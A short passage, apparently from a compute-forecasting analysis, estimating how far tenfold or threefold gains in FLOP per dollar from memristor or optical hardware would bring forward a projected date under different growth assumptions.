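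With spending flat and g near 4, a tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar would bring the date forward by 1.7 years instead of one. If software progress also slowed and g fell to 2, the same gain would bring it forward by 3.3 years. But no memristor or optical product has yet shown a tenfold gain in price-performance for large models, and a threefold gain would move the date by only about half as much.
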